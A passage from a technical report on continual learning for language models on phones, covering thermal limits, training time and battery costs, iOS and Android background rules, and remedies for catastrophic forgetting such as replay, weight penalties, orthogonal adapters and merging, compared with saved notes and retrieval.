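A phone has no fan, so the amount of heat it can give off soon limits training speed. All the long plugged-in iPhone runs slowed from about 166 tokens per second to between 83 and 89. Half of the slowdown came in the first six minutes or so, and after 32 to 38 minutes the speed was within 5% of its final level. The runs probably slowed because the chip reached its temperature limit and iOS lowered its clock frequency to keep it there. Training used a steady 4 watts or so, roughly what the phone's body can dissipate.

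Short measurements make training look about twice as fast as it is over several hours. A long run with MeBP would probably also be slower than Song and Tang's single-step timings suggest.

Once training stops, the phone recovers quickly. After an hour of continuous training, it regained half of the lost speed within four minutes and 95% within six. It might seem sensible, then, to train in short bursts with rests in between. Geyko and colleagues tested three such schedules against continuous training:

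- With a one-second pause after every step, the phone completed 8 to 9% fewer steps per hour.
- With a three-second pause, it completed 21 to 22% fewer.
- With ten minutes of training followed by two minutes of rest, it completed 11 to 12% fewer.

The pauses cooled the phone, and the three-second pause shortened each step from 5.2 to 3.6 seconds, but that saved less time than the pause added. A phone already at its thermal limit therefore trains fastest without pauses. The chip probably also uses more energy for the same work when it runs faster, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage.

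Charging seems to make the heat slightly worse. The 405-record run was 5 to 10% slower when the phone was plugged in, and the difference appeared only after the phone had warmed up.

### The cost of daily updates

Continual learning would consist mostly of small updates, and we can estimate their time and energy use from these measurements. If a user produces 2,700 tokens of new training examples a day, or roughly 2,000 words, the phone processes 8,100 tokens in three passes. At the rates for long runs, this takes about 90 seconds and 324 joules, or 0.6% of a full charge.

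This estimate extrapolates from one-off runs rather than measuring daily training. It assumes that three passes are also right for small updates, and it leaves out the time to load the model. It may overestimate the training time, because a cold phone could finish in about 50 seconds, before it heats up, though it might use more energy per token. The daily allowance of 2,700 tokens also has to include any older records used as context. The review examples averaged about 530 tokens with their context, so five would use up the allowance.

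An older phone would take longer. Based on the single-step times that Song and Tang measured on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, the same update would take about nine and a half minutes with a 3-billion-weight model and two minutes with a 0.5-billion-weight one. With the 1.5-billion-weight model, the phone also took longer per token on very short examples, needing 0.054 seconds per token for 128-token examples compared with about 0.035 for examples of 256 tokens or more. Training on several text messages at once may therefore be faster than training on each one separately.

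Retraining on the whole history takes far more time and battery than a daily update, and the difference grows every day. After a year of 2,700 tokens a day, the history holds almost a million tokens. Three passes over it would take 9.2 hours and just over two full battery charges. The daily updates would add up to the same 9.2 hours over that year, since they process the same text the same number of times.

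If the phone retrained on everything each day, the run would no longer fit into an eight-hour night after about ten and a half months, and it would take more than a day after two years and seven months. Daily retraining would take 70 days of continuous computation in the first year. Monthly retraining would take a total of about 60 hours in the first year, which is feasible for a phone that charges every night.

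Small updates to an existing adapter are therefore preferable for time, heat and battery use, provided that they don't damage what it has already learned. Replaying old examples would increase the time and battery use in proportion to the number replayed. With one old token for every new one, the daily update would still take only three minutes and 1.2% of a charge.

### What the operating systems allow

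Some of these limits are physical. The base model needs a certain amount of arithmetic for each token, the phone can give off only so much heat, and the battery holds only so much energy. An app developer can work within these limits by choosing a smaller model, adapting fewer blocks or making fewer passes. Any capable programmer can write the missing kernels. Apple and Google set the rules on background work, and outside developers can't change them.

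On an iPhone, training has to take place in an app that is open on the screen. The two likeliest alternatives are background tasks, which the system can end early. According to Apple's developer page *BGProcessingTask*, processing tasks can run for minutes, but only while the device is idle, and the system ends them when the user starts using the device. The second kind, described in Apple's *BGContinuedProcessingTask*, starts while the app is open and can continue after the user leaves it. The user can see its progress and cancel it, and the system can also end it abruptly.

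Only the second kind of task can request the graphics processor, and on the iPhone 17 Pro the system reported that none was available. *BGContinuedProcessingTask GPU access* (2026), a developer's post on Apple's developer forum, reports the same result on every iPhone tested, including the 15 Pro and 16 Pro. An ordinary background task lost access to the graphics processor within seconds of the app leaving the screen.

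The feature may be limited to iPads with an M3 chip or better. In an August 2025 post in the thread *BGTaskScheduler.supportedResources incorrectly reports no GPU support for BGContinuedProcessingTask* (2025), another developer thanked an Apple engineer for explaining this limit. The account is second-hand, but it fits the results on iPhones. The iPhone's hardware can do the work, since it trains for hours when the app is open.

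For a 90-second update, this rule is a small nuisance, because the user only has to open the app once a day and leave it open for a minute or two. It is a much bigger problem for the first run on years of old records, which would keep the screen on and the phone occupied for hours. Apple has a reason to be strict, since any app with unrestricted use of the graphics processor in the background could heat the phone and drain its battery.

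As a compromise, Geyko and colleagues suggest allowing training while the phone is charging with its screen off. Phones already put off photo indexing and backups until then. Training has no deadline, and the app can save the adapter's few megabytes after every step, so an interruption would lose very little work. Charging would reduce training speed by 5 to 10%, but training would not drain the battery.

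Android is more permissive. An app can start a foreground service, which keeps running after the user leaves the app. For apps built for Android 15 or later, Android Developers' *Foreground service timeouts* gives a limit of six hours in any 24 for two types of service, data transfer and media processing. The limit resets when the user opens the app. At the iPhone's speed, an app could train on 1.9 million tokens in six hours, enough for four of the five review histories.

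It is less clear which foreground service type a training app should use, because none is meant for training a model. Android Developers list a "specialUse" type, which is exempt from the six-hour limit, but strongly recommend that work outside the listed types go through WorkManager, Android's scheduler for background jobs, which have their own time limits. *Perubahan pada layanan latar depan*, the Indonesian edition of Android Developers' list of changes to foreground services, describes a newer rule that extends those limits to jobs an app starts from a foreground service. Google can tighten the conditions for training with any new version of Android, as it did when it introduced the six-hour limit.

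The nightly training in the student trial by Geng and colleagues showed that long training runs work on Android phones. Their framework can also slow training down to protect the battery. In a test on a Huawei phone, the charge fell below 60% after about four hours, and the program then waited between steps, so that each one took about ten minutes instead of five. If the iPhone results apply here too, slowing down saves little energy overall, but it leaves more charge for the phone's owner in the meantime.

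## Catastrophic forgetting under repeated updates

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or knowledge when a model trains on new data. Small daily updates only make sense if each one preserves what the model learned before, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that.

Repeated updates on a phone can make a language model forget both general skills from the base model, such as arithmetic or coding, and what earlier updates taught it about the phone's owner. Some remedies protect only one of these, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

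### What counts as forgetting

Suppose a phone assistant was updated in March on its owner's emails to clients, and in June it gets the owner's sign-off wrong. Later updates may have overwritten what it learned, which would be forgetting. The owner may instead have told it in May to remove everything it had learned from those emails. This would be unlearning, a deliberate attempt to remove one thing while keeping the rest. The owner may also have switched to a new sign-off, in which case the assistant still gives the old one. Or the March update may never have taught it the sign-off.

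To distinguish forgetting from a failure to learn, researchers need to test the model after every update. They usually train it on several tasks in turn and test it on all of them after each stage. Let a(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after stage i. Then a(j, j) − a(j−1, j) is the gain from training on task j, and a(K, j) − a(j, j) is the change in accuracy on that task from then until the final stage, K. The average of this change over every task except the last is called backward transfer, and a negative value means forgetting.

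### How one example damages the answer to another

A model with two weights is enough to show how forgetting happens. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The first training example has the input (1, 0) and the target 1, and the weights w = (1, 0) produce that target exactly. The second example has the input (0.8, 0.6) and the target 0. The current weights give 0.8, so they have to change.

Any weights with 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 0 would do. Gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient, which in this model points along the input, so it reaches the nearest solution:

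w = (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48)

The second answer is now correctly 0, but the first has fallen from 1 to 0.36, even though the second example did not contradict it. The loss of 0.64 is the corrected error (0.8) times the overlap between the two inputs (also 0.8). If the inputs had been perpendicular, the overlap would have been zero and the first answer would have stayed at 1.

A different update, which changes only the second weight, keeps both answers. That weight doesn't affect the output for the first input, so w = (1, −1.33) still gives 1 for the first example and gives 0 for the second. This update is orthogonal (perpendicular) to the first input. It is also larger than the harmful one, with a length of 1.33 instead of 0.8, so keeping updates small does not necessarily prevent forgetting.

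Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, derives the same result for a layer of a real network. If the rows of a matrix K are the layer's old inputs, an update D changes its outputs by KD. Any such update is a combination of input directions v₁, v₂ and so on, with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and the total disturbance is:

‖KD‖² = Σ σⱼ² ‖Kvⱼ‖²

How much an update makes a model forget depends on how strong each of the update's directions is and how much the old inputs lie along it. The number of directions, which is the rank of the update, does not matter by itself. A low-rank adapter can therefore cause a lot of forgetting if old inputs lie along its few directions.

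Sometimes two examples really do conflict. If the second one had the input (1, 0) and the target 0, no weights could fit both. Similarly, when an owner changes jobs and starts writing in a new tone, the model ought to replace the old answer. A method that preserved everything would block the update, and the gradients don't show which old answers the owner still wants.

### Does a fixed base model prevent forgetting?

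Adapters leave the base model's weights unchanged, so switching an adapter off restores the base model's behavior, but the model can still forget while the adapter is on. In the two-weight model, if (1, 0) is the base model, the harmful update is an adapter of (−0.64, −0.48). With the adapter on, the weights sum to (0.36, −0.48) and the model gets the first answer wrong. Switching it off restores the first answer exactly, but the second answer goes back to 0.8. If both examples came from the owner, the base model had learned neither, so switching the adapter off doesn't recover anything learned from the owner.

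Small language models behave the same way. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained one rank-8 adapter on three tasks in turn, with 500 examples per task and no replay. The tasks were, in order, classifying central-bank statements by whether they favour higher or lower interest rates, answering school science questions, and solving arithmetic problems. They ran this sequence on three models of about a billion weights each, with three random seeds per model. In the table, the averages before training are calculated from the reported gains, and drift measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the base model.

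| | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen 3.5 0.8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on all three tasks before training (%) | 40.4 | 38.0 | 42.5 |
| After the central-bank task | 52.2 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| After the science task | 43.8 | 61.0 | 57.8 |
| After the arithmetic task | 32.0 | 59.1 | 48.5 |
| Backward transfer at the end (percentage points) | −19.3 | +3.0 | −5.2 |
| Drift after the central-bank task | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
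| Drift at the end | 8.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

Gemma showed severe forgetting. Its accuracy on central-bank statements rose from 22% to 55% in the first stage, then fell to 31% after the science task. Qwen showed no forgetting on average. Llama's average score dropped by 9 points in the last stage, mostly because it failed to learn arithmetic rather than because it forgot earlier tasks. Training on arithmetic lowered its arithmetic score from 44% to 24%, which accounted for about 70% of the drop in its average. Arithmetic training also lowered the arithmetic scores of the other two models.

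Wu tested a fixed base on a much larger scale, with a 125-billion-weight version of Qwen3.8. The model learned to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, from 5,000 examples per language. When Wu trained a single adapter on all the languages in turn, the number of Navajo test words the model got right fell from 23 out of 64 to 8 after five more languages. Across six languages, accuracy fell by an average of 11.7 percentage points.

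General ability changed too, with the score on a set of maths problems dropping from 55.5% to 25.0%, although coding held up. Part of the maths drop was due to formatting. The scoring program counts outputs without a readable final answer as wrong, and these rose from 56 to 96 out of 128.

The study also includes a stricter version of a fixed base. Qwen3.8 has an n-gram memory, a huge table in which it looks up entries by the last two or three tokens of the text. Wu froze the rest of the network and trained only the table rows that the model looked up for each language's examples. The model's output stays exactly the same for any text that uses none of the changed rows, and its maths score barely moved (53.1%). The languages still interfered with one another because their examples shared some rows. Measured by loss on the old languages, forgetting was as bad as with the single adapter. The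 model also learned the hard languages poorly this way, getting only 6 of the 64 Navajo words correct to begin with.

These results come from one random seed and one order of languages. Phone models also don't have such a table. Wu also added an empty table to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Its 524,288 rows of 4,096 numbers would take up 4.3 GB at 16 bits per number.

### Task scores can hide the damage

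After the first stage, the three small models looked equally successful, with average accuracies between 52% and 54%. Gemma's drift was already six times that of the other two. To measure it, Paula and colleagues ran each model on a fixed set of reference prompts, with and without the adapter, and compared the probabilities it gave to every possible next token. If p is the set of probabilities with the adapter and p₀ the set without it, the drift is their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

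KL = Σ p(y) · log[p(y) / p₀(y)]

The sum runs over all tokens y in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they become more different. A phone could easily compute the sum after each update, since it only has to run some prompts twice.

How much drift should trigger a warning is less clear. Over 18 checkpoints, models that had drifted further tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.68. But when the three tasks came in the reverse order, the correlation was only −0.29, which could easily be due to chance. Qwen's drift rose from 0.4 to 3.3 in the last stage, while its average accuracy fell by only 2 points. Paula and colleagues therefore consider drift a useful sign of change, but not yet a basis for fixed thresholds. They also used unquantized models, whereas phones run quantized ones.

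The choice of prompts seems to matter most when using drift to detect forgetting. In Wu's experiment, drift on each language's own inputs, measured from when the model had learned that language, tracked forgetting closely, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Drift on general maths and code did not show which method forgot the learned languages. Checking whether an update damaged what a phone's model learned in March therefore requires some of the March records and the model's responses to them at the time.

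### Replay

In the two-weight model, replaying old examples means alternating between fitting the first example and fitting the second. Measured after each fit to the second, the model's answer to the first rises from 0.36 to 0.59 to 0.74, and eventually to 1. The weights end up at (1, −1.33), as they do with the orthogonal update. Replay requires no analysis of directions, but it needs the old example and many more steps.

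*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang et al., 2026) compared replay with other remedies on Qwen3-0.6B. The model learned up to 15 tasks in turn from 1,000 examples each, and the replay methods kept 20 examples (2%) from each task. All methods used LoRA. The table gives average scores across all tasks after the model had learned the last one.

| Method | 5 classification tasks | 15 mixed tasks | 15 text-generation tasks | Backward transfer, text generation |
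|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 47.2 | 36.0 | 8.2 | −27.4 |
| Penalty on important weights (EWC) | 51.0 | 44.8 | 32.9 | −18.6 |
| Orthogonal adapters (O-LoRA) | 59.4 | 54.1 | 23.7 | −17.5 |
| Replay at fixed intervals | 65.1 | 64.5 | 34.7 | −14.5 |
| FOREVER | 72.9 | 69.4 | 42.1 | −2.9 |
| Training on all tasks together | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 | none |

The first row is further evidence that a fixed base model can't be relied on to prevent forgetting. After learning 15 text-generation tasks in sequence, an adapter with no protection against forgetting scored 8.2, while one that learned all the tasks together scored 48.2. Adding 20 old examples per task closed most of that gap.

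FOREVER also changes the timing of replay. People forget quickly at first and then more slowly, so memory training often spaces repetitions at 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 days. FOREVER copies this pattern but measures time by how far the adapter's weights have moved, with one "day" equal to the distance they cover in the first 24 training steps. During replay, a penalty pulls the weights towards their values at the end of the previous task, more strongly when they have been changing fast. The method needs no extra forward or backward passes to decide when to replay. It beat the best earlier replay method by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, so a phone could use a simpler schedule with little loss in performance.

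Replaying data from earlier tasks preserves what the model learned from those tasks, but not its other abilities. In *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models*, Wang, Zhang and Zheng (2025) trained Gemma2-2B on a series of tasks, then tested its programming as a measure of its original abilities. With replay, backward transfer was between −1.4 and +0.8 points, so the model kept what it had learned in the series, but it solved none of the programming problems. When trained with a LoRA adapter and no replay, it still solved about 10%, so the risk of forgetting on a phone that trains only an adapter is probably smaller than the replay result suggests.

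A phone usually still has its owner's old messages, and a year of them at 2,700 tokens a day takes up only about 4 MB. The phone doesn't have the vendor's training data for the base model, but the vendor could supply a few thousand general examples with the model, or the phone could switch the adapter off and have the base model write some. If the owner deletes a message, replay would keep training the model on it unless the deletion also removed it from the replay store.

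### What replay costs

Training on a replayed token takes as much compute as training on a new one, so replaying ten old tokens for each new one multiplies an update's compute by eleven. The 90-second daily update on an iPhone 17 Pro would then take about 17 minutes, with the app open on the screen throughout, and use more than 6% of a full battery charge.

A lower ratio of old to new tokens takes less computation but revisits old records less often. A phone with a year of history would replay all of it about once a year with one old token per new one, and about every five weeks with ten. The ratio that personal writing needs is unknown. Storing 2% of the data, as FOREVER does, limits the storage that replay needs but not how many times the phone repeats each example.

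Heavy replay can also take longer than complete retraining. Daily updates with ten old tokens per new one would take about 101 hours of training in the first year. Training a new adapter on the whole history once a month would take about 60 hours, and because it mixes all periods together, later records cannot overwrite earlier ones. In the second year, monthly retraining would take about 170 hours, and replay would again take less time. A phone could also do both, with light replay every day and complete retraining a few times a year.

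### Limiting which changes an update can make

Several remedies try to find something like the harmless update (1, −1.33) without going back to old examples.

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, adds a penalty for changing weights that earlier answers depend on:

L = L_new + λ Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the old value of a weight, Fᵢ is its importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the answers, so it is high when a small change in the weight would change the answers a lot. In the two-weight model, the second weight does not affect the first answer, so its importance is zero. The penalty therefore holds the first weight in place and leaves the second free to move, which is the ideal result.

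This works so well only because the first input used a single weight. With a first input of (0.6, 0.8), both weights would be important and the penalty would discourage changing either, even though certain combinations of changes to the two would be harmless. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, EWC helped on all three sets of tasks but was always worse than simple replay. EWC must store two values for each adapter weight, about 70 MB for the 35 MB adapter that Chen and colleagues describe, and needs the old data once to measure importance.

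Orthogonal methods constrain the directions of updates instead of single weights. O-LoRA trains a new adapter for each task and penalizes any overlap between its directions and those of earlier adapters. *ELLA* (Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues) argues that this also prevents a new task from reusing what the model learned from earlier ones. Its method adds up all past updates and discourages new ones only where that sum is large. On the TRACE benchmark, with an older language model, ELLA scored 40.0, compared with 23.1 for O-LoRA and 34.0 for a LoRA adapter that replayed 2% of the old data. The storage and training time are small enough for a phone. ELLA stored 4 MB and O-LoRA 31 MB, and each pass over the data took 4.5 minutes with either method, compared with 4 minutes for LoRA alone.

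Free directions can run out. Two examples determine both weights of the two-weight model, so fitting a third that needs a different answer will change the model's output on at least one of the first two. By Wu's general limit, when m updates share q independent directions and m is larger than q, the average squared cosine between them is at least (m − q) / (q(m − 1)). For 365 daily updates in 100 directions this is 0.007, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.09. Many updates can therefore fit with little overlap, but ordinary training isn't designed to keep the overlap small.

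Sparse methods change only a few weights. The method that Wang and colleagues propose scores every weight before each task and then trains the top 0.1%. One of its two scoring rules picks the weights with the largest squared gradients on the new task. In the two-weight model, this rule would pick the first weight, and fitting the second example would give w = (0, 0). The first answer would fall to 0, which is worse than with no remedy. So changing only a few weights doesn't prevent forgetting if they are the wrong ones. The other rule gives higher scores to weights that the new examples all push in the same direction, and it preserved programming ability better. Gemma2-2B still solved 26 to 34% of the problems after the full series of tasks.

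The first step, scoring the weights, is the obstacle on a phone because it requires keeping a running total for each weight. For 3 billion weights, the totals take 6 GB at 16 bits each, about as much memory as iOS allows an app to use in total. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on server graphics processors with 40 or 80 GB of memory each.

### Learning from the model's own answers

In the two-weight model, each input has exactly one right answer, but a request to a language model has many. Training can move the model towards an answer close to what it would have written anyway or towards one that is very different. On-policy learning does the former, because the model writes several answers itself, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely.

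In *RL's Razor* (2025; ICLR 2026), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared this kind of reinforcement learning with ordinary training on given answers. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and measured forgetting with six benchmarks of general ability. They tried dozens of settings for each method so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while ordinary training lowered them substantially as it improved the new task, especially when that task was maths.

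One explanation is that a model forgets more the further its answers to the new task move from those of the base model. This difference, measured by KL divergence on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition network. In the small network, the set of correct answers closest to the original model could also be calculated, and ordinary training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from the answers the model trains on, and it is one way to get suitable ones.

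On a phone, this remedy needs no old data or extra storage, but it needs a score for each answer. A program can check a maths result but not whether a draft sounds like the owner, and the owner will not grade eight versions of every email. The phone could count an accepted suggestion as a success, though such signals are rare and reveal little about why the owner accepted it. Writing several answers per example also takes much more computation than training on an existing one. The finding about KL divergence is easier to use, because the phone can measure the drift on the new records during an update and stop early if it gets too large.

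### Separate adapters and merging

The phone could also freeze each adapter once it has finished training and start a new one for the next task or period. Later training can't damage an earlier adapter if only one is active at a time, but the adapters interfere if the phone adds them all together. Das Biswas and colleagues point out that the sum of many small adapters acts on the model like a change to the full weight matrices.

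Using one adapter at a time requires knowing which adapter suits each request. This is easy when each adapter is trained for a specific task, such as correcting German grammar. But what a model learns from a user isn't labelled by task, and writing an email to an old colleague about a new project might require what the model learned in several periods.

Storage is the other limit, and Samsung's researchers have proposed a way to deal with it. Shenaj, Bohdal and colleagues (2025), in *K-Merge*, consider a phone that downloads new task adapters over time but has room for only a few. When the slots are full, the phone compares the new adapter with each stored one by the cosine similarity of the changes they make to the model's weights. It then merges the new adapter into the most similar one:

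merged = (new + n × old) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of adapters already merged into the slot, so each adapter counts equally. A small list records which slot now handles each task. A variant called K-Merge++ merges similar adapters even before the slots are full, which saves space for dissimilar tasks.

The K-Merge++ experiments used 40 adapters, one for each combination of five jobs (such as suggesting replies or summarizing) and eight languages, on models with 1 and 1.5 billion weights. With eight adapter slots, the merged adapters performed about 80 to 90% as well as separate ones. With seven slots, the figure was 82% on the smaller model. When adapters arrived in the least favourable order, K-Merge++ still reached 82%, while plain averaging fell to 73%. A merge took at most 0.18 seconds and needed no training data.

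The loss of 10 to 20% comes from averaging. Averaging the two-weight model's old weights (1, 0) with its new weights (0.36, −0.48) gives (0.68, −0.24). The first answer is then 0.68 instead of 1, and the second is 0.40 instead of 0. Keeping all 40 adapters would avoid this loss and take about 1 GB. Samsung's researchers consider that too much, but many phone owners might accept it. At 27 MB each, a new personal adapter every month would add about 320 MB a year.

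K-Merge has not shown that merging works for personal adapters, because its adapters came from a server and each had a known task. Wu's experiment is a little closer to continual learning. Training a new adapter for each language and merging it into the base model lowered scores on the earlier languages by 7.0 points on average, compared with 11.7 when one adapter kept training. But once the phone has merged an adapter into the base model, it can't switch that adapter off unless it keeps a copy of the original model or downloads it again.

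### What a phone can supply

| Remedy | Extra storage | Old data | Extra computation | Feasible on a phone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old records, a few MB a year | Yes | In proportion to the old tokens | Yes for personal records; general examples must come from the vendor or the base model |
| Penalty on important weights | Two values per adapter weight | Once | One pass to measure importance | Yes, but weaker than replay |
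| Orthogonal updates | Past adapters or their sum | No | About an eighth more time in ELLA's test | Probably |
| Sparse updates | The changed weights | No | A score for every weight in the model | Not for a 3-billion-weight model |
| On-policy learning | None | No | Several written answers per example | Only where a program can score the answers |
| Separate adapters | About 30 MB each | No | Choosing the right one | Yes, if each has a clear task |
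| Merging | A fixed number of adapters | No | Under 0.2 seconds | Yes for task adapters; untested for personal ones |

Replay suits personal learning best, because it needs mainly what a phone already has and doesn't require the owner's activity to be divided into separate tasks. But the evidence for it covers at most 15 tasks, a much shorter sequence than a year of daily updates. The three-month student trial by Geng and colleagues compared the trained models only with an untrained one, so it doesn't show whether the trained models forgot anything they had learned in the first weeks.

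Saving a copy of the adapter before each update is a safeguard that uses few resources. The phone can then test the new version on a few old records and general prompts, and go back to the saved copy if the results are worse. Paula and colleagues plan to automate this reversal. The test can only detect losses that its examples cover, so they should cover safety behaviour as well as skills. If damage builds up over many updates before a test detects it, the phone can still train a new adapter from the original records, provided it kept them.

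## What training adds to saved notes and retrieval

Saved notes and retrieved records can also stay on the device. They need no training and are far easier for the owner to inspect and erase than an adapter. Training is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the model's answers beyond what notes and retrieval achieve.

### Learning from text alone

The simplest system stores the records unchanged and searches them. Geyko and colleagues used BM25, a formula that ranks records by the words they share with the request. A question about a boiler brings up earlier messages that mention the boiler, but not one that mentions only the heating.

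Other systems write down lessons. ACE, described in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), keeps them as separate entries in a list called a "playbook". After a task, the model writes only the new lesson, and a simple program merges it into the list, removes duplicates and tracks which entries helped or harmed later answers. GEPA instead rewrites the whole instruction prompt, tests many variants and keeps the best, but a single prompt loses detail when it has to cover many specific rules.

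In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the LessWrong writer HunterJay argues that text can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write a few notes that always stay in the prompt, plus detailed documentation to look up when needed. HunterJay's example is a model that can read a million tokens at once and needs half of them for the task. At 10,000 tokens of notes a day, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then, the vendor may have released a better model that can take over the notes and compress them. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts more than a year.

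A phone model can read far less text at once, so it would have to look up more. But saved notes suit phones well because a new base model can use them immediately, while an adapter works with only one version of the base model.

HunterJay has not tested the proposal and thinks current models write and use notes poorly. One model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up a note that had nothing to do with the question. Training might fix this. A developer could have a model write notes, give them to fresh copies of the model working on similar and unrelated tasks, and reward it for the notes that help most relative to their length.

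### The saxophone argument

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks that some skills can't be taught through notes, however well written. He imagines a queue of students who have never played the saxophone. The first tries to play, writes down what she learned and leaves. The next reads her notes before trying, and so on. Patel argues that however long the queue, no text will enable the next student to play well on the first try. He thinks the experience has to go into the brain at some point, and he expects the same to be true of many skills that AI systems will need at work.

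The example is convincing for the saxophone, because playing requires breath and finger control that comes only with practice. It applies to a phone assistant only if the assistant cannot yet do the task well and the owner's records contain enough examples for it to learn from.

A language model can usually write emails in many styles already, so it may only need to know which one the owner prefers. It could learn a lot from saved notes, as a trained clarinettist picking up the saxophone could from a page of notes. The model can also read the owner's actual emails, which show the style more directly than notes do.

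Training is also limited by the amount of practice available. HunterJay points out that even a month of one person's work is very little training data. Training on so little may bring out abilities the model already has, but it can't reliably teach new ones. A skill that is too hard to pass on in notes may therefore also be too hard for an adapter trained on one phone to learn. In that case, the saxophone argument better supports training by a company with millions of sessions, the case much of Patel's essay discusses.

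*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post in a LessWrong sequence on continual learning, says it is plausible that text-based learning will be good enough to automate most white-collar jobs. It allows that the hardest open-ended work, such as cancer research, may need weight updates, and quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes. He considers a system that invents new fields, and then further fields that build on those, without human input. He thinks keeping whole new fields in the prompt can't work, because language models struggle with large amounts of interrelated material unlike anything in their original training. He also doubts that weight updates would be enough.

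A phone assistant needs to know who the owner's colleagues are, what their projects are called and how the owner likes to write. Notes can easily hold the names. Writing style is a better candidate for training, because people have habits they couldn't list.

Patel also gives a reason chatbot companies might prefer notes even if training worked better. Servers are efficient when thousands of requests use the same weights at once. By his rough estimate, serving one person with a completely separate set of weights could be over 100 times less efficient. Small adapters avoid much of this inefficiency, and the argument doesn't apply to phones, where the model serves only one person.

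### Notes can interfere with one another

In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that learns from notes can still forget, even though adding a note leaves the older notes unchanged. Gemini 3.6 Flash, with its weights fixed, worked through blocks of 50 tasks, and after each block they tested it on every kind of task in the series. They compared GEPA with ReasoningBank and Meta-Harness. ReasoningBank stores lessons from finished tasks and retrieves the one most similar to the new request. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the notes and the program code around the model.

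Averaged over four series of tasks, accuracy ended 1.4 to 3.7 points above its starting level, but some gains had been much larger at first. In one series, the model first handled requests with missing details, which it had to ask the user for. It then handled complete requests, where unnecessary questions counted against it. During this second stage, GEPA's gain on the incomplete requests fell from 15.5 points to 2.5. ReasoningBank's fell from 12.5 to 4.5, probably because the two kinds of request look alike and retrieval brought up the wrong lesson. When the tasks came from very different fields, ReasoningBank showed almost no forgetting.

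*Continual Learning Bench*, which covers six fields from software engineering to forecasting disease outbreaks, provides evidence that systems that learn from their context or from saved memories often rely too heavily on what they have just observed. On a phone, such mistakes are at least easy to undo, because old versions of the notes take up almost no space and a person can see what changed.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study led from UC Berkeley, compares storing what a model learns in text with storing it in the model's weights. Qwen3-8B learned three tasks in turn, from 500 examples each: using software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. GEPA, a text-based method, improved the finance results by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared during the biology stage. ACE, also text-based, showed a milder version of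 the same pattern. Only a form of self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It trains the model to keep its predictions close to those of a copy from the previous stage.

This result favours training the weights, but the training changed all 8 billion of them, which is far beyond what a phone can do. The two text methods also had no access to the earlier examples, whereas a phone can search its old records. In a separate test, a program carried out long chains of actions whose effects built up from one step to the next. ACE's notes and ordinary fine-tuning both beat the unadapted model at every chain length in that test.

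A phone could also combine training with saved notes. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 16.4% of a hard set of 221 problems. Optimizing its prompt afterwards raised this to 19.3%, and adapting the prompt and weights together raised it to 21.2%. When the jointly trained weights ran with a prompt written for the base model, the score fell to 17.9%. An adapter may therefore work best with the notes that were in the prompt during its training, and rewriting those notes later could reduce its benefit.

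### Predicting what one person would choose or write

Unlike these experiments, LaMP, a benchmark for personalization, uses people's own records. Each of its seven tasks gives the model a question along with the same user's earlier records. In four tasks, the model has to predict the user's choice: a product rating, a film tag, a news article's category, or which of two papers the user cited. In the other three, it has to write a news headline, a scholarly paper's title or a tweet as the user would.

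Geyko and colleagues first compared retrieval with task adapters. Retrieval placed the four most similar records in the prompt. The task adapters were trained on other people's records and contained nothing about the user being tested. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the first four tasks and ROUGE-1 for the writing tasks. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the model's text shares with the user's, on a scale from 0 to 100.

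| Task | Base model | With retrieval | With task adapter | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation identification | 50.0 | 54.9 | 53.6 | 71.6 |
| Movie tagging | 13.6 | 27.8 | 46.8 | 54.7 |
| News categorization | 25.6 | 54.2 | 64.6 | 74.1 |
| Rating prediction | 43.7 | 64.8 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| News headlines | 13.6 | 14.8 | 17.6 | 21.1 |
| Scholarly titles | 33.1 | 33.6 | 45.5 | 48.2 |
| Tweets | 39.5 | 41.4 | 51.6 | 53.5 |

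The task adapter alone scored higher than retrieval on all but one task. Its lead ranged from 3 points for news headlines to 19 for movie tagging, and its prompts were only a fifth to half as long. Retrieval did better on citation identification, where the only clue is the user's earlier writing. On that task, the base model did no better than chance without that writing. Combining the adapter with retrieval gave the best results on every task.

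This is evidence for teaching a model the task rather than for having it learn from the phone's owner. A vendor could train these adapters once and send them to everyone. In Patel's example, the task adapter would correspond to the saxophone lessons, and training it required data from many people. Adding the user's own records to the prompt still raised the adapter's score by 18 points on citations and by 2 to 10 points on the other tasks.

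### What a personal adapter adds

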